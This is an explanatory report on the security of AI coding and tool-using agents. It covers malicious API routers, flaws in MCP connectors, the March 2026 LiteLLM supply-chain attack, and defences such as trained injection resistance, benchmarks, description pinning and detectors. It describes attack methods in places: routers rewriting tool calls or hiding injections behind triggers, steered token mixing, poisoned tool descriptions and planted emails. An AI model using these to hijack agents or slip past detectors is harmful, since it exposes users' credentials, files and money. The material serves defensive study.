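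In the full study, described in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, the researchers opened an account with each router and ran a coding agent through it in a sandbox. The agent's tasks involved running shell commands, installing packages and changing files. The sandbox executed every tool call the router returned, while monitoring software checked for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. The researchers also exposed their own credentials as bait, including keys for Amazon's cloud service (AWS) and the key to a small Ethereum wallet. They counted a router as injecting code only if it had rewritten a tool call to use a command or package an attacker controlled.

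| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Hid the injection behind a trigger | 0 | 2 |
| Led to use of a planted AWS key | 0 | 17 |
| Drained the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

One of the two routers with triggers worked normally for the first 50 requests. The other injected code only when the agent was running without human approval on a project written in Rust or Go. A customer who tried either router for an afternoon could easily have concluded it was safe.

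About 2% of the routers tested injected code, but this figure doesn't estimate the rate among routers in general. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026), a commentary on the study, notes that the researchers sampled the part of the market most likely to cause trouble and that the paid group was very small. One bad router out of 28 paid ones is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 18%. The 2% may also be too low for the routers tested, because some could have injected code only under conditions that the tests didn't create.

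The figure for stolen keys also doesn't show which router stole each one. Routers often buy their access from other routers, so a request may pass through several before it reaches the model provider. When somebody later used a planted key, the researchers knew which router they had sent it to, but any router further along the chain might have leaked it. The customer is exposed either way, so choosing an honest router isn't enough if that router buys from a dishonest one.

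Two further experiments by Liu and colleagues showed how this happens. In the first, they deliberately leaked an OpenAI key in forums and chat groups that router operators use. Other people ran 100 million tokens of GPT-5.4 traffic through it, including several sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the second, they set up poorly secured routers as decoys. Other operators, or their suppliers, sent about 2 billion tokens of customers' traffic through them. The researchers could see 99 different credentials in 440 Codex sessions, 401 of which were running tool calls without asking for approval. These users had probably never heard of the decoys, because a client sets only the first router in the chain.

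#### What the agent sees

*Your Agent Is Mine* mostly measured what routers do. A later study, *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, examined what happens to the agents that use them. It tested Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode with 400 hand-designed injections. It assumed an honest model provider and changed only what the router delivered.

The injections came in four levels. At the simplest level, the router replaced the model's response with a malicious tool call. At the second, it kept the response and added a call at the end, so the agent still did its assigned work. At the third, it also rewrote the model's explanation to fit the added call.

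At the fourth level, the router generated a new response one token at a time. It ran the same model on two versions of the context, one ordinary and one steered towards the malicious call, and drew each token from a mixture of the two predictions:

*p* = *α* · *p*(steered) + (1 − *α*) · *p*(ordinary)

Here *α* sets how much weight the steered version gets. The aim is a response that contains the attacker's call but otherwise reads like the model's normal writing.

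Without extra protection, none of the four agents stopped any injection at any level. The agents never saw the original responses, which makes this less surprising.

Extra protection on the user's side helps somewhat. Liu and colleagues tested a gate that let shell commands download only from approved sites and install only approved packages. It blocked every attack in their synthetic test and wrongly stopped 1% of harmless commands. But when the attacker knew about the gate and hosted the malicious file on an approved site, the gate missed every attack. They also screened tool calls for suspicious features, which caught 89% of plain injections and about half of those that just swapped one package name for another. The later study found that lists of permitted actions and review by a second model reduced the damage but didn't fully prevent it.

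### Flaws in local connectors

Some proxies run on the user's computer, so an attacker who takes over the proxy may also take over the computer. One popular example, mcp-remote, lets assistants that only support local MCP servers connect to remote ones. In 2025 the security company JFrog disclosed CVE-2025-6514, a flaw in mcp-remote with a severity score of 9.6 out of 10. It let a malicious server run commands on the user's computer as soon as mcp-remote connected to it.

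The Model Context Protocol's guidance now describes this kind of fault. During login, the server sends the client the address of a web page to open. If the client opens it through the operating system's command shell, a malicious server can send an address that the shell partly interprets as a command. The attack doesn't involve the model and can happen before the user has asked it anything. BeyondMachines' *Critical remote code execution flaw in mcp-remote exposes AI Systems to compromise* reports that the flaw was most dangerous on Windows, where an attacker could run any shell command, and that mcp-remote version 0.1.16 fixed it.

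A wider dispute concerns how local servers start. To connect to a local server over stdio (standard input and output), the assistant launches it by running a command from its configuration, and MCP's developer kits run whatever command they find there. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* (2026) argues that this is a vulnerability in MCP itself. The company's researchers found products in which outsiders could change the configuration, and they ran commands on six live services. They listed ten flaws in individual products, including LiteLLM. They also submitted a harmless test entry to 11 public directories of MCP servers, and nine accepted it.

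Anthropic declined to change the design. In a reply quoted in flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, the company described the design as a deliberate part of stdio and "a secure default". The maintainers of FastMCP, a popular toolkit for building MCP servers, also said they didn't consider it a vulnerability, and LangChain said that application developers were responsible for checking untrusted input. The MCP project's security policy now lists behaviours that its maintainers consider intentional and won't accept as vulnerabilities.

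The maintainers are right that software for starting programs has to start programs. The danger comes when a developer's product lets strangers choose which program to start, and that is the developer's mistake. But so many products make this mistake that the default probably does too little to prevent it. OX Security suggests that the developer kits should run only commands from an approved list. That would help, although one flaw in the company's own table involved bypassing such a list by passing unexpected arguments to a permitted command. The estimate of 200,000 vulnerable servers also deserves some caution, since OX Security confirmed 7,374, according to flyingpenguin.

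### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

A company can choose an honest router, configure it carefully and still install a version an attacker has tampered with. This happened to some LiteLLM users on 24 March 2026, when somebody uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the public index Python developers install software from. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the company discovered the problem and was the first to report it to PyPI.

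LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) confirms the attack. The malicious code searched the machine for cloud credentials, database passwords, SSH keys and other secrets, then encrypted them and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Version 1.82.8 also added a file that Python can execute whenever it starts, so the code could run even if nobody launched the router.

The first malicious version appeared at 10:39 UTC, and PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, and chief technology officer, Jaff, reports that PyPI and the LiteLLM team had removed both versions by 16:00. That's a short time, but automated systems often install the newest version of a package without anybody choosing it. Some users may not have known they had LiteLLM, because other agent software installs it as a component.

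LiteLLM believes that the attacker first compromised Trivy, a security scanner the company used when building its software, and stole the credentials needed to publish on PyPI. *The Cost of Proxies* instead attributes the attack to dependency confusion, in which an attacker gets a build system to fetch a malicious package in place of a private one with the same name. LiteLLM's explanation seems more likely because the company had access to the publishing records, although it was still investigating when it gave this explanation and called the incident "suspected".

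LiteLLM's hosted service and official container image were unaffected. The image uses specific, preset versions of its components, so it didn't pick up the new packages. LiteLLM has since rebuilt its release process and begun signing its images so users can check that an image came from LiteLLM. The malicious code stole secrets, and LiteLLM's account doesn't mention any altered tool calls. But code inside a router could have altered tool calls too, and the affected companies would have had no more protection than the customers of a dishonest operator.

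### Faults that a patch cannot fix

Developers know how to prevent most of the mistakes in proxies run by honest operators, and they have already fixed many of them. A dishonest operator is harder to guard against because the operator decides what software the proxy runs.

In *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, Liu and colleagues propose that model providers sign their responses. The signature would cover the model's name, the tool, its arguments, the reason the response ended, and a random number from the client, which would stop a router from reusing an old response. The agent's software would check the signature before running any tool call. If a router had changed a recipient or a shell command, the check would fail. The researchers knew of no major provider that signed responses when they published in April 2026.

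Signed responses would stop the attacks in the four-level study if the agent refused unsigned calls, but they would not stop a router from changing the request. A router could add instructions to the manager's prompt, let the model respond to them and deliver a response with a valid signature. The proposed fields don't include the prompt, though a provider could add a fingerprint of the request it received, and the client could check it against the request it sent. Many routers also translate between providers' formats, so the client would need the original signed response as well as the translated one.

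A signature on the response can't protect secrets either, because the router reads them when it forwards the request to the provider. It also wouldn't help against a malicious MCP server, which produces its own results and could sign false ones.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* tries to protect both directions by running the router inside sealed hardware. The processor hides the router's memory from the machine's operator and produces a signed statement of which program is running, which the client checks before sending anything. In the study's tests, the design blocked all four kinds of malicious-router attack with little added delay. Users still have to trust the hardware's maker and whoever reviewed the program, but that is better than trusting an anonymous seller. The statement only identifies the program, so a sealed copy of agentgateway from before version 1.4.0 would still have had the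 same inspection fault.

Users can also avoid the problem by connecting directly to the model provider, without a router. Those who need a router can choose an operator with a known identity and a contract, or host one themselves. Hosting one means keeping up with security releases, which can be demanding. For example, every final release of LiteLLM published before 9 August 2026 has the flaw that lets a logged-in user steal the company's provider keys.

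## The case for training models to resist injection

Language model developers can intervene before a call reaches any proxy, by making the model less likely to write a harmful one.

One argument for this approach follows from the problem of identical requests. The model's context contains the manager's question, the ticket and the markers showing where each piece of text came from, none of which the email server has. The operator of a model router would need another language model to interpret the same material, and planted text could mislead that model too.

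A trained model can also handle cases that nobody listed in advance. To block the GitHub leak with a written rule about content, someone would have had to anticipate salaries, plans to move abroad and everything else a user might want to keep private. A model's training data has given it a rough sense of what people want to keep private.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the test report released with the model in July, points out that one text planted on a public web page can compromise any agent that processes it. By the same reasoning, training a model to ignore such text protects every agent that runs on it. The manager's company could connect a twentieth MCP server and get the same protection without writing a new rule. However, a text that gets past one copy of a model will probably get past the others.

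Finally, the results have improved quickly. In late 2025 Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, found that a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Those were good results for the time. By the summer of 2026 Anthropic had stopped reporting that benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases.

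### How training changes what a model obeys

The most basic method is to teach the model to rank instructions by their source. In 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an "instruction hierarchy", in which the application developer's instructions take priority over the user's, and both take priority over any text that tools return. They generated training examples in which lower-ranking text contained instructions, and trained the model to follow those instructions if they were compatible with the higher-ranking ones and to answer as if they were absent if they conflicted. For the poisoned ticket, the training target would be the summary the model would have written if the ticket had contained only the complaint about the invoice.

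Ranking instructions works for the customer's ticket because nothing the customer writes should change what the manager asked for. It is harder when the user wants the agent to act on other people's text. A user who asks an agent to address the open issues on GitHub has given strangers' requests some authority, and a model that ignored every instruction in a tool result couldn't do the job. MCP's tool descriptions and skills have no obvious rank either. The model has to follow them to use the tools correctly, and the WhatsApp demonstration exploited this.

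A model may not follow the ranking reliably when an attacker has worded an injection carefully. Adversarial training addresses this. The developer runs the agent on ordinary tasks, plants injections in the tool results and adjusts the model's weights to favour responses that complete the user's task and ignore the planted text. The scoring has to reward both completing the task and ignoring the injection, because a model rewarded only for resistance might learn to refuse any ticket that contained an instruction, including a customer's request to be called back.

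In its ideal form, adversarial training looks for the weights *θ* that solve

min over *θ* of the average over tasks *t* of [ max over attacks *a* of *L*(*θ*, *t*, *a*) ]

where *L* is a penalty that is high when the model obeys the attack or fails the task. The inner part asks for the worst possible attack on each task. Nobody can compute that, because an attack can be any text at all, so developers substitute the worst attacks they have found. How well the training works therefore depends on how good their attackers are.

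Human attackers are slow and expensive, so developers also use automated ones in training. One model writes an injection, the target agent runs on a task containing it, and the attacking model receives a reward if the agent obeys. The attacking model improves over many rounds, and the developer uses its successful injections to train the next version of the agent. OpenAI described a loop like this in December 2025 for Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. In one attack the automated attacker found, a planted email caused the agent to send the user's resignation when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

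Developers publish less about these methods than about the results. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 describes the later stages of training only in general terms, as meant to produce an assistant that follows the company's written values for Claude. Outsiders can't tell from this how much each method contributed to the results.

### Safeguards that run beside the model

Developers also run separate classifiers alongside the model. Some of these are probes. In machine learning, a probe is usually a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and estimates whether some property is present. A simple probe computes

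*p* = *σ*(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are values learned from labelled examples, and *σ* converts the total into a probability. This costs little because the model has to compute *h* anyway. A developer could train such a probe on tool results with and without injections, and have the software raise an alarm when *p* passes some threshold.

Anthropic runs what it calls prompt injection probes in many of its products. They inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag apparent injected instructions. The company doesn't explain in the card how it builds them. Some products also offer "auto mode", which adds a second classifier to block potentially dangerous tool calls. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both layers independently, because one works on incoming data and the other on outgoing actions. The design is reasonable,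 but even though the layers work at different points, both might miss the same attack, such as text that reads like ordinary work and asks for an ordinary-looking action.

When interpreting published results, it is important to know whether resistance comes from the model or from these safeguards, because only resistance trained into the model is automatically present wherever the model is used.

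### The Gray Swan benchmark

The main comparison across developers is Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark. It grew out of a public competition in which people attacked leading models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Gray Swan removed duplicate attacks, kept those that worked well across several models, and ran them against models that had not been targets in the competition.

The July version had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, covering coding, tool use and control of a computer through its screen. The attacks were designed to cause harm that would be hard to undo, such as leaking private data, deleting files or making payments. An attacker had a 2.0% chance of succeeding against Opus 5 within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. On a single attempt, the rates were 0.2% and 0.5%. All the models used extended thinking, reasoning step by step before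 acting, and the Claude models ran without extra safeguards.

Gray Swan had enlarged the benchmark to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks by 1 September, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 appeared. The table shows the chance that an attack succeeds within 15 attempts.

| Model | July, 28 scenarios | September, 37 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | not tested | 1.0% |
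| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | not given |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | not given | 9.2% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 43.9% | not given |

In September, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most robust model not made by Anthropic, and most of the other developers' models were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested these models through their developers' public services, which may include extra safeguards. If they do, the comparison understates Anthropic's lead. But Anthropic chose to publish this benchmark, and the comparison predates OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4.

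The rate for Opus 5 more than doubled between July and September. The newer benchmark has nine more scenarios and hundreds more attacks, and Gray Swan ran it with Anthropic's cybersecurity and biology classifiers on, as Anthropic now requires of outside testers. When one of these classifiers flags a request to a newer model, an older model may answer instead. The change shows how much a published rate depends on the test, even when the model has the same name.

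Customers who choose a cheaper model may lose some protection. Luna was more than twice as easy to attack as Sol, the most capable model in the same family. A company that uses a router to send routine jobs to a cheaper model could weaken its defences without changing anything else. But developers can narrow this gap. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports a large improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work.

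Fable 5.1's remaining failures were mostly in computer use, where the failure rate within 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. The tool-use result is encouraging because tool use is the closest of the three to the manager's support-ticket assistant. But the test used a fixed set of attacks that people wrote against other models, and Anthropic itself warns that fixed sets can give a false sense of security.

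### Coding, computer use and browsers

Anthropic therefore also tests its models against attackers that improve with practice. For coding and computer use, it uses Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which gets 200 attempts at each scenario. The browser test uses attacks by professional testers, with 10 attempts per scenario. The table shows the September results with thinking on. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios with at least one successful attempt.

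| Test | Model | Without injection safeguards | With injection safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original attacker | Opus 5 | 2.68%, 27 of 40 | 0.39%, 11 of 40 |
| | Fable 5.1 | 9.26%, 31 of 40 | 2.05%, 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Opus 5 | 90.93%, 40 of 40 | 18.21%, 40 of 40 |
| | Fable 5.1 | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| | Sonnet 5 | 19.47%, 36 of 40 | 15.76%, 35 of 40 |
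| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.18%, 1 of 14 | 0.18%, 1 of 14 |
| | Fable 5.1 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
| Browser | Opus 5 | 2.09%, 7 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 |
| | Fable 5.1 | 2.64%, 10 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 |

The safeguards are probes alone in the coding and computer-use tests, and auto mode in the browser test.

#### Coding

In July the original attacker succeeded in 0.56% of attempts on Opus 5, about a twelfth of its 7.03% rate on Opus 4.8. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and it succeeded in nine out of ten attempts on Opus 5. The low July rate on Opus 5 was evidently due in large part to the original attacker's limits.

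Anthropic calls the new test highly permissive. The attacker practises on the same 40 scenarios that Gray Swan uses for the evaluation. A real attacker usually doesn't know the target's exact set-up and risks detection with each attempt. The 91% result shows that training has not removed the weakness and that a determined attacker with enough practice can find it, but it doesn't measure the chance that an email will hijack a coding agent. Anthropic plans to make this test its main coding benchmark.

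The results for Fable 5.1 are harder to interpret because an unrelated safeguard interfered. When Anthropic's cybersecurity classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1, the older Opus 4.8 answers it. This happened to about 64% of requests in the stronger coding test, and attacks succeeded only when Opus 4.8 answered. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

That result is remarkable, but it doesn't quite show that Fable 5.1 is immune. The classifier diverts requests that look like hacking to the older model, so it may have diverted the most dangerous attacks and left easier ones for Fable 5.1. Customers also use the whole system, including the older model. The classifier guards against one kind of misuse but has made the product easier to attack in another way, and Anthropic is working on this problem.

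The probes help much more with some models than with others. They cut the stronger attacker's success rate by four-fifths on Opus 5 but by only about a fifth on Sonnet 5, from 19.47% to 15.76%. This may be because the attacks that still get past Sonnet 5 are also the ones the probes tend to miss.

#### Computer use

In computer-use results Anthropic reported in July, replacing the model reduced successful attacks far more than adding probes as a safeguard did. Without probes, attacks succeeded in 7.14% of attempts on Opus 4.8 with thinking and 0.54% on Opus 5. Adding probes to Opus 4.8 lowered its rate only to 5.11%.

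These figures depend on the model being allowed to think. In September, Gray Swan corrected earlier tests in which some runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking. The rate for Opus 5 without thinking was 3.57% in the corrected test, compared with the 0.39% Anthropic had given. An operator who switches thinking off to save time or money could lose much of the protection.

#### Browsers

The most widely reported result was in browser use. In July, Anthropic tested Opus 5 on 129 scenarios held out of training, and no attack succeeded with auto mode on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* shows how some of the press interpreted this result. Without the safeguards, at least one attack succeeded in 11 scenarios with thinking and in 15 without it.

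The same test indicates how much the safeguards contributed. Opus 4.8 failed in 81 scenarios on its own and in one with auto mode. Mythos 5, a more capable model, went from 71 failures to none. Auto mode could therefore make even a poorly defended model look almost perfect on these attacks. Opus 5 was still an improvement over Opus 4.8, failing in only 11 scenarios without auto mode, but training alone did not reduce its failures to zero.

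Zero failures in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true failure rate of around 2%, even for new scenarios of exactly the same kind. Anthropic explains that the attacks in September's revised test of 110 scenarios came from tests against the older Opus 4.7, so nobody had adapted them to the newer models or to auto mode.

Sonnet 5 did better than all of these models when they ran without safeguards. With thinking, it failed in 9 of the 129 July scenarios, while the more capable Mythos 5 failed in 71. If robustness followed from intelligence, Mythos 5 should have done much better. Something in how Anthropic trained the two models probably made the difference, which supports the case for training.

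### What developers publish and concede

Anthropic has continued to report progress since September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matches or outperforms Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it covers, but warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model simply as more resistant to injection. The company released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and the contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows that the model's system card again has a section on prompt injection in agents.

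This level of detail has not been standard. VentureBeat compared disclosures from an earlier generation of models and found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 and Google's for Gemini 3 lacked Anthropic's breakdown by surface and number of attempts. It also cites an independent test of GPT-5.2 by the company Promptfoo, which measured jailbreaks, or attempts by the user to get a model to break its own rules. Their success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the attacker could continue over several turns. Jailbreaks are different from prompt injection, but the result shows why a buyer would want to know how a model holds up under repeated attempts.

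The prompt injection sections of Anthropic's cards also omit an important figure, the rate at which probes and auto mode block legitimate work. A classifier could stop every attack by blocking every tool call, so without that rate it's hard to judge how good a result of zero successful attacks is.

Developers don't claim that training will eliminate prompt injection. The Decoder reports that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, and compared it to scams and social engineering, which people have learned to reduce but not eliminate. Anthropic says it continues to strengthen the safeguards around its models. It appears not to rely on the model alone, since Claude Cowork, the product in which it ran the browser tests, always uses the probes, even when auto mode is off.

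Anthropic describes these safeguards as features of its own products, so a company that builds an agent on one of these models can't assume it will get them and should ask which ones apply. If none do, the rates measured without safeguards are more relevant, including the 91% for Opus 5 against the stronger coding attacker.

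## The case for inspecting traffic at the proxy

A company that can't rely on its model provider's safeguards can add its own in a proxy. In the support-ticket example, the proxy could check the ticket before the model reads it and check the email before the email server sends it.

Such a check works with any model, which matters because some models resist attacks far better than others. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models through 12 set-ups, 11 of them agent frameworks. More than half of the scenarios used poisoned tool descriptions. Attacks succeeded in 0.4% of runs with Claude Fable 5 and 49.7% with Amazon's Nova Pro. The choice of framework usually mattered much less, with success rates between 23.4% and 26.1% in nine of the 12 set-ups. None of the set-ups deliberately checked tool descriptions for attacks.

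The researchers sent five reports about this to four organisations, which rejected all of them. LangChain's developers replied that their library is meant to pass on a server's information unchanged. Microsoft pointed out that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted. A company that wants these checks therefore has to add them itself, which it can do with a proxy, without changing the framework or the model.

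The operator of a proxy can also respond to a new attack faster than a developer can train and release a new model. If somebody publishes a new kind of poisoned ticket in the morning, the operator could have a rule against it by the afternoon. *CAITLYN* (2026) describes monitoring software that can share new attack signatures between installations, although this feature is off by default to protect users' privacy.

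A gateway can keep a complete record of tool calls because every call passes through it. The NSA recommends logging each call's exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a cryptographic fingerprint of the result.

Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) announced a beta version of one such proxy, mcp-context-protector. The user configures the assistant to connect to the proxy, which then connects to the real server. The proxy uses MCP on both sides, so it works with any MCP application and server.

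### Pinning tool descriptions

When a user adds a server, the proxy mcp-context-protector blocks all of the server's tools and withholds their descriptions from the assistant. To unblock them, the user reads and approves the server's instructions and tool descriptions in a separate command-line program. The proxy saves the approved text and compares it with what the server sends later. It blocks any tool that is new or has changed, and blocks the whole server if the server's general instructions have changed.

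A proxy can do this without storing the full text. The gateway in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage computer clusters, records a hash of each tool's metadata at approval. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the text. If *d*₀ is the approved description and *d* is the current one, the proxy allows the tool only when

*H*(*d*) = *H*(*d*₀)

Nobody knows how to write a second description with the same fingerprint under a modern hash function *H*, so changing even one letter triggers the block.

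Pinning would have stopped the attack in Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration, where the server replaced its harmless description after the user had approved it. None of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli examined compares a server's descriptions over time.

The protection depends on the first review, and an attacker may hide text from the reviewer. Terminals interpret certain control characters as commands, which can make text disappear from the screen. During a review, mcp-context-protector replaces the character that starts these commands with the visible letters "ESC".

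Frequent updates are also a problem because reviewers may stop reading the changes. Trail of Bits suggests that organisations with fast-changing servers have security engineers review the changes centrally. Servers can now publish skills as well as tools, so a proxy would need to pin skills too.

### Scanning descriptions for instructions

Pinning doesn't help if the approved description was malicious from the start. A proxy can therefore scan descriptions for suspicious text before anyone approves them.

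Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner with three rules. It flagged descriptions that contained a command followed by a tool name or web address, included encoded text, or exceeded 500 characters. It rejected 20 of the 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions from public servers. The first rule alone would have rejected all 20. Six of the nine false alarms were descriptions that properly referred to another tool, with wording such as "Use read_text_file instead".

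Some of the 25 missed attacks were outside the description, in places such as tool results. Others resembled a policy statement or used another language. The failure to catch attacks in other languages is serious because instructions in Chinese or German, presented as a compliance requirement, succeeded in 66.0% of runs.

A language model can interpret tool descriptions more flexibly than fixed rules can. In *MCP Tools*, Beretta, Carlock and Pease asked a model to look for malicious tools, and it flagged a daily-quote tool whose description told the agent to add a hidden 0.5% fee to payments and divert the money. They present this as a demonstration, not a production-ready method. An attacker can also test descriptions against such a model until one passes, as the automated system in the *MCP-ITP* study did.

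### Classifying tool results

Tool results change with every request, so nobody can approve them in advance. Instead, mcp-context-protector can pass each one to a guardrail, a program that looks for injections. The proxy came with support for LlamaFirewall, a guardrail toolkit from Meta. If the guardrail flags a result, the proxy quarantines it and sends the assistant an error message. The user can then inspect the result and release it if it is harmless.

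Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors, including LlamaFirewall's Prompt Guard 2, on tool results from two simulated agent environments. AgentDojo covers office work, travel, banking and workplace chat, and τ-bench covers customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu first ran the correct tool calls with no attack present, so the results were certain to be harmless. Liu then planted injections, repeated the calls and labelled every result that changed as injected.

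The table shows some of the results. The two middle columns use each detector's normal setting and count a task as blocked if the detector flags any of the task's results. The last three columns show the share of injections caught when the detector is set to flag 1% of harmless text. BIPIA is a benchmark made of emails, tables and code.

| Detector | Harmless results flagged, AgentDojo | Harmless tasks blocked, AgentDojo | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
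|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

PIGuard did best on BIPIA, but it caught almost no injections in AgentDojo and flagged the message "Password updated." as an attack. Its training data included 1,116 inputs from BIPIA. The data also included most of the attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. When the attacks appeared inside tool results, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those it had trained on and 55.8% of those it hadn't. Detectors apparently learn the format of their training examples as much as the attacks, so a company needs to test a detector on its own agents' tool results.

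The results for Horizon-Labs are the best evidence for this approach. Its developers trained it on text resembling tool results, and Liu found no overlap between its training data and the benchmarks. But all the attacks were fixed in advance, and Liu treats the detection rates as upper bounds because an attacker who adapted to a detector would lower them.

A proxy can detect injections without knowing what the user asked for. mcp-context-protector doesn't know, because MCP servers receive only the calls addressed to them. The best specialised detectors, which didn't see the user's request, did better than two small general-purpose models that Liu gave the request along with each tool result. Those two models caught between 54% and 78% of injections in the two agent environments.

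### One MCP defence, audited by its developers

In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited CASCADE, a detector they had built. CASCADE applies rules to each text and compares it with known examples. It then allows the text, blocks it or refers it to a person.

In one run on 3,479 attacks and 1,521 harmless texts, CASCADE referred 68.5% of all the texts to a person. If referrals count as detections, it caught 94.77% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 11.70% of the harmless texts. If only blocks count, it caught 0.80% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 1.51% of the harmless texts.

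Real traffic would produce a smaller share of referrals because it contains far fewer attacks. But CASCADE also referred about 10% of the harmless texts, and at that rate a million harmless results would produce roughly 100,000 referrals. With a language model reviewing some of the uncertain cases, CASCADE blocked 42.28% of attacks and 4.73% of harmless texts. Each review took about 2.5 seconds.

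The test texts also made detection too easy. About two-thirds of them were other texts placed inside one of five standard wrappers, and each wrapper appeared only with attacks or only with harmless texts. A rule that checked only the wrapper would have caught 72.84% of the attacks with no false alarms. On texts without wrappers or duplicates, CASCADE's detection rate fell to 85.84% and its false-alarm rate rose to 21.13%, with referrals counted as detections.

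### Checking outgoing data for secrets

If an injection gets past the earlier checks, the proxy can still inspect what the agent tries to send. This check doesn't depend on how the attacker worded the injection. Beretta and colleagues describe a ticket that gets a coding agent to reveal access keys by calling them "apples". A detector might miss that ticket, but the keys would still have their usual format when the agent sent them.

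The NSA recommends either an outgoing proxy that filters connections to external services or a data loss prevention system, which searches outgoing traffic for sensitive material. Trail of Bits suggests that developers could add data loss prevention to mcp-context-protector.

Searching for the format of a key usually causes fewer false alarms than searching for related words. CASCADE has a guard that searches for both, although in the audit it inspected incoming text instead of outgoing text. It blocked 23 harmless requests, mostly because they contained words such as "password" or "token". One was a request for advice on creating strong passwords.

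Customer records are harder to recognise because names and invoices have no distinctive format. The proxy in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) uses a language model to check another model's answers for personal details and technical secrets. A message containing a customer's details isn't necessarily an attack, since the manager may have wanted them sent. An attacker could also tell the agent to encode the data before sending it.

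### When most alarms are false

Even a detector with good test results can produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose one million tool results pass through a proxy and 1,000 of them contain injections. A detector that catches 95% of the injections and wrongly flags 1% of the other results would raise 950 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
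| 1,000 injected results | 950 | 50 |
| 999,000 harmless results | 9,990 | 989,010 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 alerts are real, or about 9%. In general, if *π* is the share of results with injections, *r* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

*rπ* / (*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*))

The false-alarm rate in this example would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the alerts to be real. Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely help.

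The rate of one in 1,000 is an assumption, but calculations from measured error rates also show that most alerts are false when attacks are this rare. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports that when harmless inputs outnumber injections by 999 to 1, only 7.0% of one detector's alerts are real and 3.8% of another's. At 9 to 1, the figures are 89.3% and 81.3%. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) found that a detector of hijacked agents raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one, even when 2% of the runs were attacks.

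Some detectors may be accurate enough. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 1,872 harmless results in Liu's two agent environments. But its actual false-alarm rate could still be about 0.16%, or roughly 1,600 false alarms per million results. A company would need a much larger test to know whether the rate is low enough.

#### Blocking, alerting and second checks

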